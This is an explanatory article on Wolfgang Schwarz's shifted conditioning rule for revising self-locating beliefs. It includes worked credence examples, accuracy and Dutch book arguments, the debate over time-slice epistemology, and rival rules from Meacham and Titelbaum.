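# Schwarz's shifting-and-conditioning rule for self-locating belief

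## How the rule updates beliefs about when and where one is

Self-locating beliefs are about when or where one is, such as the belief that it is Monday, rather than what the world is like, such as the belief that water boils at a lower temperature on mountains. They can go out of date as time passes. Someone who rightly believes on Sunday that it is Sunday must drop the belief by the next morning, although nothing has shown it to have been wrong. In *Changing minds in a changing world*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2012) proposed a single rule for revising self-locating beliefs along with all others. According to the paper's abstract, the believer shifts each possibility forward to the next point where information arrives, and combines this with the standard Bayesian response to new evidence.

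### Credence, conditionalization and centred worlds

The standard response comes from Bayesian epistemology, which treats belief as a matter of degree. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that obeys the probability axioms. Let P₁ stand for an agent's credences before some evidence E arrives and P₂ for her credences afterwards, where E is everything she learns. Conditionalization is the rule that, for every proposition A,

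P₂(A) = P₁(A | E) = P₁(A & E) / P₁(E), provided P₁(E) > 0.

The agent sets her credence in every possibility that conflicts with the evidence E to zero, then scales up her credences in the remaining possibilities so that they sum to 1 and keep their ratios. For example, someone who learns that a fair die has landed on an even number raises her credence in a six from 1/6 to 1/3.

Bayesians have usually modeled beliefs as probabilities over possible worlds, which are complete ways for the universe to be. David Lewis argued in 1979 that possible worlds are too coarse for this. His best-known case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) discusses, involves two gods who know exactly which possible world they inhabit. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither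 knows which of the two he is, even though there is no further fact about the universe for him to learn.

Lewis represented the knowledge the gods lack using finer possibilities called centred worlds. A centred world is a maximally specific possibility that also fixes who and when one is in the world. Meacham (2010), in *Unravelling the Tangled Web*, defines it as a triple of a world, a time and an individual. Schwarz (2015), in *Belief update across fission*, prefers to treat centred worlds as basic, because the triple does not single out one position for a time traveller who is present twice at the same moment. A centred proposition is a set of centred worlds, and its truth can vary within one world. For example, "it is Monday" is true at some times and false at others. An uncentred proposition, such as "the coin landed heads on 3 May", has the same truth value at every time and for every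 person in a world.

### Where conditionalization breaks down

Suppose Maria is certain on Sunday that it is Sunday, so her credence in "it is Monday" is 0. The next morning she looks at a reliable calendar and receives evidence that entails that it is Monday. That evidence also had credence 0, so conditionalizing on it would require dividing by zero, and the formula yields no answer. Meacham makes the same point with a subject who watches an accurate clock and ought, at each tick, to become certain of a time to which she had given no credence. If Maria's evidence is less specific, such as the sound of rain, conditionalization does yield an answer, but it wrongly leaves her certain that it is Sunday, because conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1.

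The problem also arises when the agent is uncertain what day it is. Let Maria's credence be 0.8 that today is Sunday and 0.2 that it is Monday. A night passes, and in the morning she learns only that it is no longer Sunday. Conditionalizing on this removes the Sunday possibilities and leaves her certain that it is Monday. But her credence should now be 0.8 that it is Monday and 0.2 that it is Tuesday. Conditionalization gets this wrong because it applies evidence about her new position to credences about her old one, as if the two positions were the same.

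In *Diachronic Norms for Self-Locating Beliefs*, Schwarz (2017) distinguishes three reactions to this failure. Some philosophers conclude that the objects of belief must be uncentred. Others keep centred propositions but deny that any norm governs how beliefs in them change over time. The third reaction, which Schwarz adopts, is to replace conditionalization with a norm that allows for the agent's movement.

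### The rule in two equivalent forms

A centred world settles the agent's past and future as well as her present, so it also settles which centred world comes next for her. For example, the centred world that Napoleon occupied on New Year's Eve 1805 already includes his death on St Helena. The successor of a centred world is the one the same agent occupies when she next receives information. For any proposition A, let "next A" be the proposition that A is true at the successor of one's present centred world. If A is "it is Monday" and the agent will next receive information tomorrow morning, "next A" is true today if and only if today is Sunday.

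Schwarz calls his rule shifted conditioning. Its first form has two steps. The agent forms a shifted credence function P₁⁺ by moving the probability of every centred world to its successor, so that P₁⁺(w) = P₁(next w) for each centred world w. She then conditionalizes the result on her new evidence:

P₂(A) = P₁⁺(A | E), provided P₁⁺(E) > 0.

The second form does everything from the earlier standpoint:

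P₂(A) = P₁(next A | next E).

The new credence in A equals the old credence that A would be true at the next point, given that E would be true there.

The two forms agree whenever every centred world with positive credence has exactly one successor. "Next A and next E" is then true in the same centred worlds as "next (A and E)", because there is only one next point at which A and E can be true. So P₁(next A & next E) = P₁(next (A & E)) = P₁⁺(A & E). Likewise, P₁(next E) = P₁⁺(E). Dividing the first equation by the second gives P₁(next A | next E) = P₁⁺(A | E). The proof fails with two successors, since A might be true at one of them and E only at the other. Schwarz (2025) states the rule in the second form in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, and his derivation also assumes that no two centred worlds share a successor.

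In the simplest case, an agent knows everything, including her own position, so all her credence is on one centred world. The shift moves that credence to the world's successor, and she remains omniscient without having learned anything. If her credence is instead divided in the ratio 5:4:1 among three centred worlds, and the evidence is compatible with all three successors, her credence in the successors has the same ratio. If the evidence excludes the third successor, her credence is divided 5:4 between the other two.

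When the evidence bears on the date, conditioning changes the shifted credences about what day it is. Suppose Maria again has credence 0.8 that today is Sunday and 0.2 that it is Monday. She thinks a newspaper arrives with probability 0.9 on Mondays and 0.3 on Tuesdays, and she expects her next information tomorrow morning. The next morning, she sees a newspaper.

| Possibility the night before | Old credence | Successor | New credence |
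|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday, newspaper tomorrow | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | Monday, newspaper | 0.72 / 0.78 ≈ 0.92 |
| Sunday, no newspaper tomorrow | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | Monday, no newspaper | 0 |
| Monday, newspaper tomorrow | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | Tuesday, newspaper | 0.06 / 0.78 ≈ 0.08 |
| Monday, no newspaper tomorrow | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | Tuesday, no newspaper | 0 |

After the shift, but before Maria looks at the doorstep, her credence in Monday is 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.8, the same as her credence in Sunday the night before. Seeing the newspaper then raises it to about 0.92. If the doorstep had been empty, her credence in Monday would have fallen to 0.08/0.22, or about 0.36. The second form of the rule gives the same figures without an intermediate stage. The night before, Maria's credence that it was Sunday, conditional on a newspaper the next morning, was 0.72/0.78, or about 0.92.

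Beliefs about events can likewise change just because time passes. In an example from Meacham, a woman watching a clock is sure that Mount St Helens erupts either at this moment or at the next, and thinks the two equally likely. Her credence that the volcano has erupted is 1/2. One tick later it should be 1, even if she has heard nothing from the mountain. The shift produces this result because every possibility to which she gave some credence has a successor at which the eruption has happened.

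### Which point counts as next

The rule links an agent's credences only at adjacent points, for a reason that applies to any rule of this type. If Maria computed her Tuesday credences directly from her Sunday credences and Tuesday's evidence, she would ignore whatever she learned on Monday. Adding Monday's evidence to Tuesday's would not fix this, since "there is a newspaper on the doorstep" may have been true on Monday and false by Tuesday. Applying the rule once each time evidence arrives avoids the problem, because Maria conditions on each piece of evidence while it is true and her resulting credences carry its effect forward.

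A shift that reached beyond the next moment would also let experiences confirm theories they don't support. Schwarz's blog post *Mike Titelbaum on Shifting and Sleeping Beauty*, from late 2008, describes a theory on which each of us will have every humanly possible experience exactly once in life. Suppose one's new credence in the theory had to equal one's old credence in it given that today's experience occurs at some time. The theory guarantees this and its rivals do not, so the experience would count in the theory's favour. So would every other experience, and one's confidence in the theory would rise steadily whatever happened. If the condition is instead that the experience comes next, the theory gains no support from guaranteeing that it occurs eventually.

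The size of the shift depends on what the agent foresaw, not on how much time actually passed. Someone who falls asleep unsure whether she will wake before or after midnight gives credence to some centred worlds whose successors lie before midnight and to others whose successors lie after it. When she wakes, her credence is split accordingly, however long she slept.

In another blog post, *Belief update*, Schwarz contrasts this "pushing" approach with "pulling" accounts, on which the agent first judges how much time has passed and then shifts her old credences by that amount. He tests them on the case of a patient about to enter a medical coma. She is 90% confident that the doctors will wake her after a week and 10% confident that they will wake her after a day. She also knows that, either way, she will wake with a strong feeling that only a day or two has passed. Since she expected the feeling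 in both cases, it isn't evidence for either, and she should stay 90% confident that a week has passed, as shifted conditioning implies.

A pulling account that relies on the patient's feeling of how long she slept does not leave her 90% confident that she slept for a week. Suppose that, based on this feeling, she assigns probability 0.9 to an interval of one day and 0.01 to an interval of seven. The week possibilities then contribute 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 of credence to the moment of waking, and the day possibilities contribute 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Once she conditionalizes on having just woken, she is about 91% confident that she slept for a single day. If she instead corrects the feeling first and assigns the intervals her considered probabilities, 0.9 for a week and 0.1 for a day, she counts her earlier opinion twice. The products are then 0.81 and 0.01, and she ends up almost 99% confident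 of the week. To get 90%, the probability of each interval has to depend on which possibility the patient is shifting, which more or less turns the account into Schwarz's.

An inner sense of time can still provide evidence under shifted conditioning. If the patient had expected to feel different after a week than after a day, she would conditionalize on how she feels, as she would on a date she read from a calendar.

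### Titelbaum's tank and the meaning of "next"

Michael Titelbaum, whose rule for self-locating belief Schwarz had criticised in the 2008 post, replied in a comment of 12 January 2009. Titelbaum's rule applies only if the agent has some description of the present moment that she is certain is correct. Schwarz's rule has no such restriction, and Titelbaum called this "crazy". He asked readers to imagine that "next" meant "in five minutes". An agent is certain that it is noon, and someone puts her into a sensory deprivation tank where she cannot tell how quickly time is passing. At noon she was certain that in five minutes it would be 12:05, so the rule would require her to be certain at 12:05 that it is 12:05. But rationality, Titelbaum argued, surely does not require people to track time perfectly. He foresaw the answer that "next" means the next point where new information arrives, but objected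 that he did not really understand the talk of a "next point".

The first half of the objection is much weaker once "next" has its intended meaning. If an agent does not know when her next information will come, her centred worlds have successors at different times. Meacham works through a case in which a subject stops looking at a clock, gives credence 1/2 to her next evidence arriving at a particular time, and on receiving it has credence 1/2 that it is that time. The rule therefore permits her to lose track of time. It also permits this when sensations keep arriving. Suppose the agent in the tank thinks each gap between sensations is equally likely to last one second or two, independently of the others. After 100 gaps, her estimate of the elapsed time has a mean of 150 seconds and a standard deviation of 5. After 10,000 gaps, the standard deviation has grown to 50.

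If she was certain at noon that nothing would reach her until exactly 12:05, the rule requires her to be certain of the time at 12:05, however lost she feels. Schwarz seems willing to accept this, since in the post he defends the rule even for agents who cannot recover their earlier credences from memory.

Schwarz replied in 2015 that the rule does not depend on a prior understanding of "next". Anyone studying how beliefs change over a period can model it as a discrete series of centred worlds, with evidence arriving at definite points, and any such model supplies a successor relation. He adds that extending the mathematics to a continuous stream of evidence is routine, and that real belief change is plausibly discrete anyway. The modeller can even place the next point well into the future, provided the agent's later evidence reflects any relevant evidence she receives in between.

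The rule works well for clocks and calendars, where models with coarse and fine time steps give the same credences. Applying it twice, with evidence E₁ and then E₂, amounts to conditionalizing the original credences on "next E₁, and E₂ at the point after that". If the agent was certain of E₁ in advance, E₁ drops out, and one long step gives the same result as two short ones. The rule is less satisfying where people disagree about which later state continues an earlier one, as they may after memory erasure or when one person splits into two, because the modeller has to choose a successor relation before applying it. In comments on his blog post *How to change one's mind*, from March 2008, Schwarz conceded that "successor" was a placeholder still to be filled in. Meacham, who relies on a similar relation, also writes that he has no account of it.

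### Where the rule came from

Schwarz introduced a draft titled "Believing in afterlife: conditionalization in a changing world" in the March 2008 post. It started from two kinds of rational belief change, learning about one's present situation and adjusting to changes in it, which nearly always occur together in practice. He then rewrote the draft and, in *How to change one's mind again*, announced a new section that turned the traditional arguments for conditionalization into arguments for the revised rule. The final version appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in June 2012. The 2015 paper on people who split in two began as part of the same manuscript.

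Meacham had meanwhile reached the same rule for ordinary cases. His "predecessor conditionalization" of 2010 sets the new credence in A equal to the old credence that A would be true for one's successor, given that E would be true for that successor. He had discussed a version of it in 2007. Schwarz notes that engineers and computer scientists had long used a similar two-step method before either philosopher, and cites Steven LaValle's 2006 textbook *Planning Algorithms*. For instance, a robot that tracks its own position can shift its probabilities to allow for its expected motion, then correct them with a sensor reading.

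Philosophers have been slower to adopt the idea. In a later blog post, *Dynamic rationality*, Schwarz wrote that he did not think he and Meacham had convinced anyone that their norm was the correct one. He had come to believe that this was because most philosophers do not accept that past beliefs directly constrain present ones.

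## Arguments for the rule, and whether past beliefs bind at all

Schwarz adapted traditional arguments for conditionalization to his own rule, and his later papers develop two of them in detail, one about accuracy and one about betting. Both use the agent's earlier beliefs to evaluate an update, so they support his rule only if those beliefs bear on what she should believe later, which many philosophers deny.

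### Expected future accuracy

Schwarz gives the most general version of the accuracy argument in a 2025 paper on Sleeping Beauty, adapting a result that Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved for ordinary conditionalization in 2006. He compares update dispositions, which are ways an agent might be set up to respond to whatever evidence she receives. A disposition μ assigns to each centred world v the credence function μ(v) that the agent would adopt there. She can respond only to her evidence, so μ must assign the same credence function to any two centred worlds where her evidence is the same.

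An accuracy measure V gives a score V(P, w) to a credence function P at a centred world w, and the score is higher the closer P is to the truth at w. The argument needs V to be strictly proper, meaning that any agent with credences P expects P to score better than any alternative. In symbols, Σ P(w) · V(P′, w) reaches its maximum only when P′ = P. Without this condition, an agent could expect to score at least as well by switching to different credences with no new evidence.

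If only accuracy in the actual world counted, the best disposition would make the agent certain of the whole truth no matter what she learned. A dogmatist who happened to guess right would then be ideally rational. Schwarz therefore averages over all the centred worlds the agent might occupy, weighted by her credence in each. Since she will hold her new credences at the next point, he scores them there and not at her present position. With s(w) for the successor of w, the expected future accuracy of μ is

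EV(μ) = Σ_w P₁(w) · V(μ(s(w)), s(w)).

Shifted conditioning maximizes this quantity. The shifted function P₁⁺ gives each successor the credence that its predecessor had, so the same sum can run over the successors v:

EV(μ) = Σ_v P₁⁺(v) · V(μ(v), v).

Now group the successors by the evidence E that the agent receives at them, and write μ(E) for the credence function she adopts on receiving E:

EV(μ) = Σ_E P₁⁺(E) · Σ_{v in E} P₁⁺(v | E) · V(μ(E), v).

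For each E, the inner sum is the score that someone with credences P₁⁺(· | E) would expect μ(E) to get. Because the scoring rule is strictly proper, this sum is greatest when μ(E) is P₁⁺(· | E). The agent's response to one piece of evidence does not limit her response to another, so she maximizes the total by maximizing the inner sum for each E, which is what shifted conditioning does.

In Maria's newspaper example, which credence does better depends on whether the penalty applies to her position in the morning or the night before. She went to bed with credence 0.8 that it was Sunday and 0.2 that it was Monday. Let the penalty for her credence in "it is Monday" be its squared distance from the truth. If she still has credence 0.2 in Monday the next morning, her expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.8² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.52. If she shifts her credence to 0.8, the expected penalty is 0.16, and if she also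 conditions on whether there is a newspaper on her doorstep, it falls to about 0.11. If the penalty applied to her position the night before, the expected penalty would be 0.16 for a credence of 0.2 and 0.52 for a credence of 0.8, so the outdated credence would do better.

The proof assumes that each centred world has exactly one successor. If a world has two, the new credences receive two scores, and the formula does not determine how to combine them. Schwarz also assumes that no two worlds share a successor. The proof does not need this assumption, because a shared successor could receive the sum of its predecessors' credences. However, Schwarz noted in 2015 that when two agents with different beliefs merge into one, the merged agent generally cannot follow the rule with respect to both.

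Other idealizations are that the number of possibilities is finite, that the agent identifies her evidence perfectly, and that her choice of disposition makes no difference to the facts. The last condition would fail for a patient whose recovery depends on her confidence that she will recover.

Schwarz's 2015 version of the argument measured inaccuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between credences and truth-values. He assumed that the agent becomes certain of her evidence E, and asked which other credences would minimize expected future inaccuracy. For each proposition A, the best credence is P₁(next (A & E)) / P₁(next E), as shifted conditioning prescribes. The 2025 argument is stronger because it works for every strictly proper score and derives the agent's certainty in E rather than assuming it.

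### Guaranteed losses

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee her a loss. In a diachronic Dutch book, she accepts some of the bets now and others after new evidence arrives. Schwarz wrote in 2015 that his 2012 paper had shown that every systematic alternative to shifted conditioning exposes an agent to such a loss. The argument applies only to systematic alternatives because the bookmaker must know in advance how the agent will respond to her evidence.

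The standard way to exploit someone who departs from conditionalization also works for centred beliefs if the early bets concern what will be true at the next point. Suppose Maria's rule is to shift her credences but ignore newspapers, so that she will have credence 0.8 in Monday whether or not one comes. The night before, her credence that the next day is Monday, given that a newspaper comes, is about 0.923. A bookmaker sells her a ticket for $92.31 that pays $100 if the next day is Monday, with a full refund if no newspaper comes. He also sells her a ticket for $9.60 that pays $12.31 if a newspaper comes. She regards both prices as fair.

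If there is a newspaper in the morning, Maria will sell the Monday ticket back for $80, because her credence in Monday is then 0.8. She loses $12.31 on it. The newspaper ticket's payout covers that loss, but she has still lost the $9.60 she paid for the newspaper ticket. If there is no newspaper, she gets a refund on the Monday ticket and again loses $9.60. When a rule makes the new credence too high instead of too low, the bookmaker buys the Monday ticket from her at night and sells it back at a higher price in the morning. He still sells her a newspaper ticket, which pays the difference between those two prices, and she again loses what she paid for it.

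Such losses can arise even if no bet concerns the agent's position. In the blog post *Self-locating belief and diachronic Dutch Books*, Schwarz considers a popular rival rule on which the agent first eliminates only the possible worlds where her evidence is true nowhere. In his example, she starts with credence 1/2 in world 1 and 1/4 each in worlds 2 and 3. She knows that she will learn either E, which is true somewhere in worlds 1 and 2, or E′, which is true somewhere in worlds 1 and 3. Either way, her credence in world 1 rises to 2/3. Before learning this evidence, she will accept a bet that costs her $3 if world 1 is actual and pays her $3 otherwise. Afterwards, she will accept a bet that pays her $2 if world 1 is actual and costs her $4 otherwise. Together, the bets lose her $1 whichever world is actual.

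If a proposition A is certain not to change its truth-value, shifted conditioning cannot guarantee that the agent's credence in A will rise. Her old credence in A is a weighted average of her credences in A given each thing she might learn next, so those credences cannot all be higher than her old one.

In 2015 Schwarz also proved the converse, that an agent who follows shifted conditioning is safe from diachronic Dutch books. Suppose a bookmaker had one against her. It would include later bets, such as one offered after she learns E that pays $X if A is true and $Y if it is false. She accepts this bet if its expected payoff is positive by her new credences, and her new credence in A is P₁(next A | next E). The later bet therefore has the same expected payoff as an earlier bet, conditional on "next E", that pays $X if "next A" is true and $Y if it is false. The two bets also pay the same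 amount in every possible case. Replacing each later bet with its earlier counterpart therefore gives a set of bets that are all made at the same time and still guarantee a loss. John Kemeny proved in 1955 that no finite set of bets can guarantee a loss for an agent whose credences obey the probability axioms. Schwarz adapted the argument from Brian Skyrms, and it does not cover cases where one agent splits into two.

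Neither argument shows by itself that an agent ought to do later what looks best now. The blog post *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018) states the norm that the betting theorem supports for uncentred beliefs as a requirement on plans. If a person has certain credences and, at the same time, a plan for responding to each possible piece of evidence, the plan should be to conditionalize. Someone who plans correctly on Sunday and ignores the plan on Monday does not violate this requirement. A norm about how beliefs change needs the further assumption that the earlier assessment binds the later self. Schwarz accepts that the mathematics does not rule out denying this assumption.

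### The case against diachronic norms

A diachronic norm directly relates an agent's earlier beliefs to her later ones. Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss both argued in 2015 that there are no such norms. On the view that Moss calls time-slice epistemology, whether an agent is rational at a time depends entirely on her mental state at that time. A common form of this view is evidentialism, on which rational credence depends only on present evidence. Past beliefs then matter only through the agent's present evidence about them.

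One reason for this view is that rationality seems to concern how things look from the agent's present perspective. Her past credences may be as inaccessible to her as a stranger's, and it is hard to see how something she cannot consult could make her irrational. Even if she can consult them, it isn't obvious why they should have special authority. Suppose she knows her earlier credences and those of two other people whose judgment she trusts at least as much as her own. David Christensen asked in 2000 why she should then update her own credences and not theirs, or some mixture of the three.

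Another reason comes from puzzles about personal identity. *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* quotes Hedden's example of a machine that scans a woman in New York, vaporizes her and creates exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Under conditionalization, the original woman's beliefs constrain a duplicate's only if the two are the same person. Hedden thinks we can say what the duplicate should believe without settling whether they are, because only her present evidence matters. He also rejects replacing identity with psychological continuity, because he considers any such relation normatively arbitrary.

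Forgetting is the most familiar problem. Someone who was once certain what she ate on a particular evening may have no idea a month later. She violates shifted conditioning as well as conditionalization, because neither lowers a credence of 1 in a fact about the past. Yet few people would call her irrational, and Timothy Williamson wrote in 2000 that "forgetting is not irrational". If he is right, the rule is too strict.

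### The second-order version

The 2012 paper offers another version of the rule to readers who share these doubts. It is second-order in that it concerns the agent's beliefs about her own beliefs, and it applies at a single time. For ordinary conditionalization, Schwarz gives it as

P₂(A | P₁(A | E) = x) = x.

On the supposition that her earlier credence in A given E was x, the agent's present credence in A should be x. The counterpart for shifted conditioning is

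P₂(A | P₁(next A | next E) = x) = x.

If she is certain of her earlier credences and right about them, she ends up with the same credences as under the diachronic rule. Otherwise she averages the credences she might have had, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose Maria can't remember whether her earlier credence that it would now be Monday, given her evidence, was 0.9 or 0.5, and thinks the two equally likely. Her present credence in Monday should then be 0.7. If her earlier credence was in fact 0.9, the diachronic rule would require 0.9 instead.

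This version allows forgetting and respects the idea that only the present perspective counts. But it does not settle how confident the agent should be about her own earlier credences, so it relies heavily on some further norm. In 2010, Meacham proposed a similar averaging rule for uncentred beliefs, for Bayesians who want only the present state to matter. Hedden's substitute for conditionalization does not use the agent's earlier credences at all. He assumes that there is a single rational prior probability function, which the agent conditionalizes on her total present evidence.

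*Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* raises a problem for Hedden's rule. If something seemed true to an agent a moment ago but now seems false, and she remembers how it seemed, her total evidence may include a contradiction. With centred evidence this would happen constantly. A person who learned at noon that it was noon, and remembers this at one o'clock, has to replace "it is noon" in her evidence with "it was noon then", which requires some view of how that moment relates to the present one. Shifted conditioning makes this replacement automatically by moving each possibility forward.

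### Schwarz's reply

Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, answers that the worry about access rests on a misunderstanding. Conditionalization is a norm on how one belief state should develop into the next, and does not require the later agent to look up her old credences and revise them. The earlier state matters because it is where the process starts, and the agent need not be able to inspect it. In a blog post, Schwarz contrasts this with deferring to an expert. To adopt an expert's beliefs about what is happening nearby, one first has to know where the expert is. An agent needs no such information about her earlier self, because her previous credences are what the update operates on.

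He gives a similar answer about personal identity. Whenever an updating process produces one belief state from another, we can ask how that process should work, whether or not the two states belong to the same person.

Schwarz also thinks time-slice epistemology is far more radical than it seems. If it were correct, any coherent mental state could rationally follow any other. If one-second segments of many rational people were joined in random order to make a single creature, each segment might be faultless, but we would not recognize the whole as a rational agent. Similarly, someone who watches two apples go into an empty box and one come out should believe that one apple is left, which requires her to remember what she saw a moment before.

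He rejects Williamson's claim about forgetting as far as ideal rationality goes. Ideally rational agents never lose information, just as they never need to work through a mathematical proof. For people with limited memories, some forgetting may still be the best policy. Rejecting the claim removes the inconsistency, but it means that the ideal rule may be wrong for anyone who forgets.

Schwarz's positive argument uses cases where an agent's evidence deteriorates. Ordinary forgetting is a poor test because holding a belief can itself be evidence for it. For example, a person may still believe what a biologist once told her about frogs but have forgotten the conversation. If she usually forms such beliefs on good grounds, the fact that she holds this one is evidence that it is true. Schwarz therefore uses stranger examples.

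In the case he calls Vat, someone decides to build a duplicate of her own brain and keep it alive in a vat. On Monday, when she starts work, she is confident that she is not a brain in a vat. On Friday she switches the duplicate on, and it has the same kinds of experiences and apparent memories as she does. Three assumptions imply that her evidence no longer favours either possibility:

- Her evidence makes it highly probable that the world contains two such brains and that she has one of them.
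- If two positions in the same world are internally alike, her evidence is compatible with both or with neither.
- If it is compatible with both, it supports them equally.

Evidentialists who accept these assumptions must say that her credence in being an ordinary person should fall to about 1/2. Schwarz thinks she should remain confident that she is one. Given her Monday beliefs, nothing she learned during the week counted against this, and she may even have known in advance everything she would learn.

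He argues that following the evidence would have further drawbacks. She would stop being confident that she was ever a child or went to school, and could foresee on Monday that her beliefs were about to become less accurate. She would also lose money. Suppose she duplicates her whole body and its surroundings. On Monday she pays $0.90 for a deal that pays $1 if she once went to school. On Saturday, now undecided, she pays $0.40 for one that pays $1 if she did not. She spends $1.30 in total to receive $1.

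She could even manipulate her own beliefs. If she found a lump in her neck that might be cancer, she could have someone make 100 duplicates of her, all with harmless lumps. According to the evidentialist, she should then be about 99% confident that her own lump is harmless. This is the most damaging charge, because evidentialism is supposed to rule out wishful thinking. An evidentialist might answer that the mistake is commissioning the duplicates, and that the resulting belief is reasonable for someone who can't tell which person she is. Schwarz responds that an epistemically rational agent should be immune to such blatant self-deception.

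The accuracy and betting objections depend on whose future beliefs count. If the builder stays certain that she is the original, her duplicate will be equally certain, and wrong. Their squared errors are then 0 and 1, which average 0.5. If both instead have credence 1/2, each has a squared error of 0.25. So staying certain is better if only the original is the builder's successor, but dividing her credence is better if both are successors and count equally. Schwarz acknowledges that his argument requires the duplicate not to be her successor, and that this isn't obvious. To make it more plausible, he suggests building the duplicate by randomly altering copies of somebody else's brain until one happens to match hers. This helps, but his argument still relies on the successor relation, for which he has no general account.

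An evidentialist could also reply that the builder has real memories of her childhood while the duplicate has only apparent ones, so their evidence differs. To answer this, Schwarz describes a treasure that is equally likely to be in a red, a green or a blue chest. An agent sees inside the red chest on Monday and the green one on Tuesday. If she finds the treasure, someone resets her mind overnight to the state it would have been in if the chest had been empty. If the treasure is in the blue chest, on Wednesday she has real memories of two empty chests, which make her highly confident that it is there. If it is in one of the others, she has a real memory of only one empty chest, and her credence in blue should be 1/2. So her credence in blue rises from 1/3 wherever the treasure is, and she could have predicted this from the start.

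This is a serious problem for an evidentialist who appeals to real memories. It does less to support diachronic norms, because the agent cannot reliably retain what she learned either. Schwarz himself recommends that she compensate for the threat to her memory by keeping credence 1/3 in each chest.

Schwarz had noticed the tension with evidentialism by March 2008, when he wrote in a blog comment that one should sometimes believe something strongly without being able to point to any evidence for it. At the time, he was unsure what to make of such beliefs. By 2025 he was defending them, though he had little hope of persuading committed evidentialists.

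Schwarz says the same resistance to diachronic norms is why his and Meacham's rule has persuaded nobody. In *Dynamic rationality*, he wondered how conditionalization became orthodox if philosophers never believed in such norms. He finds the rejection of these norms extremely implausible. If evidence were just present sensory input, people would have to give up most of their beliefs about their surroundings whenever they closed their eyes. Evidentialists must therefore mean something richer by "evidence", but in his view they rarely explain what.

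Schwarz's diagnosis does not fit some philosophers who oppose him. They let earlier credences constrain later ones about uncentred matters, but have the agent work out her position in time from her present evidence alone. Schwarz sees no good motivation for this combination, and asks why yesterday's credences should constrain today's beliefs about the world but not today's beliefs about the date.

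## Rival rules, and agents with more than one successor

The combination that Schwarz finds unmotivated is popular. Joseph Halpern, Christopher Meacham and Rachael Briggs each proposed a version of it between 2006 and 2010. Other philosophers do shift self-locating beliefs forward but measure the shift differently. Meacham's later rule differs from Schwarz's only when an agent has more than one successor.

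### Updating only uncentred beliefs

An agent who follows the first kind of rule conditionalizes her credences in uncentred propositions on the uncentred part of her evidence. If her evidence is that there is a newspaper on her doorstep, the uncentred part is roughly that someone, at some time, finds a newspaper on their own doorstep. She then divides her credence in each possible world among the positions in that world that fit her full evidence.

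The thought behind this is that learning where one is should not change one's view of what the world is like. In 2008, Meacham defended it in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs* with a rule he credits to Halpern and Mark Tuttle. Suppose someone has credence 1/2 in each of two worlds, A and B, and might occupy either of two positions in each. She gives all four positions credence 1/4, and then rules out one position in A. If she conditionalizes over centred worlds, the remaining three positions get 1/3 each and her credence in A falls to 1/3. Under Meacham's rule, her credence in A stays at 1/2, all of it on the one position left there. He compares credence to water in a tank divided by inner walls into cells, one for each world. Shrinking a cell raises the water level in that cell only, and water flows over the walls only when a cell disappears.

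Meacham's rule derives credences from fixed prior probabilities, and the priors for positions at 6:01 need not match those for positions at 6:00. Meacham therefore calls for a separate principle of continuity to keep beliefs about position steady. Shifted conditioning doesn't need one, because it moves the credence of each possibility to its successor.

A more serious problem arises with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible result of a measurement occurs, each on its own branch of the universe. In Schwarz's example, an agent has credence 1/2 in this interpretation and is about to make a measurement with two possible results, M and T. She divides the rest of her credence equally between worlds where only M occurs and worlds where only T does. When she sees M, the uncentred part of her evidence is that M occurs somewhere, which excludes only the worlds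 with T alone. Her credence in many worlds therefore rises to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. It would also have risen to 2/3 if she had seen T. Each further measurement doubles the odds of many worlds, so after ten she would be about 99.9% confident in it, whatever the results.

The many-worlds interpretation guaranteed that M would appear on some branch and T on another, so no result could have counted against it. This is a problem for defending the increase on the grounds that the interpretation guaranteed M while its rival gave M only an even chance. The agent also learns that she herself is looking at M, and conditioning on that excludes the T positions in branching worlds as well as the T worlds without branching.

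The rule also exposes her to a sure loss of $1, through the same bets as in Schwarz's three-world example. She bets $3 against many worlds before the measurement, and afterwards she takes a bet on many worlds that wins $2 or loses $4.

Briggs offered a proof that a version of the rule is safe from sure-loss bets. The proof converts any such bets against the agent into sure-loss bets against an imaginary person who has only uncentred beliefs and conditionalizes in the ordinary way. An earlier theorem shows that no such bets can be made against this person. Schwarz replies that the theorem applies only if the possible pieces of evidence are mutually exclusive. "M occurs somewhere" and "T occurs somewhere" are not, because both are true if there are many worlds.

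Meacham himself recognised the difficulty in a 2010 paper. In his example, if a coin lands tails, an agent splits into two people, one in a black room and one in a white room. If it lands heads, she stays one person, and a second toss decides the colour of her room. Under Meacham's 2008 rule, her credence in heads drops from 1/2 to 1/3 once she sees the colour, whichever it is. He found it hard to see how the evidence could justify this drop.

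### Replacing "now" with a fixed description

Titelbaum (2008), in *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs*, observes that conditionalization works well for claims whose truth-values do not change. He therefore restricts it to cases where the agent remains certain of everything she was certain of before. He handles other cases by translating claims about "now" into claims that meet this condition.

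His example is Olga, who wakes to find her clock blinking "6 a.m.", a sign that it reset during the night. She is certain that it is wrong by a few hours at most. She goes back to sleep, and when she wakes again the clock is blinking "2 p.m." Conditionalization gives no sensible credence that it is now afternoon, because on first waking she was certain that the clock did not read 2 p.m. But she can describe the present as "the second time I awaken". Her credence that it is afternoon should equal her earlier credence that it would be afternoon at her second awakening, given that the clock would then read 2 p.m.

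A second principle justifies the translation. Under this principle, adding claims about "now" to a model does not change its results if, at each time, the agent is certain that every such claim has the same truth-value as some claim with a fixed description. Titelbaum's main argument for the principle is that the whole framework gives the right answers in stories where those answers are undisputed.

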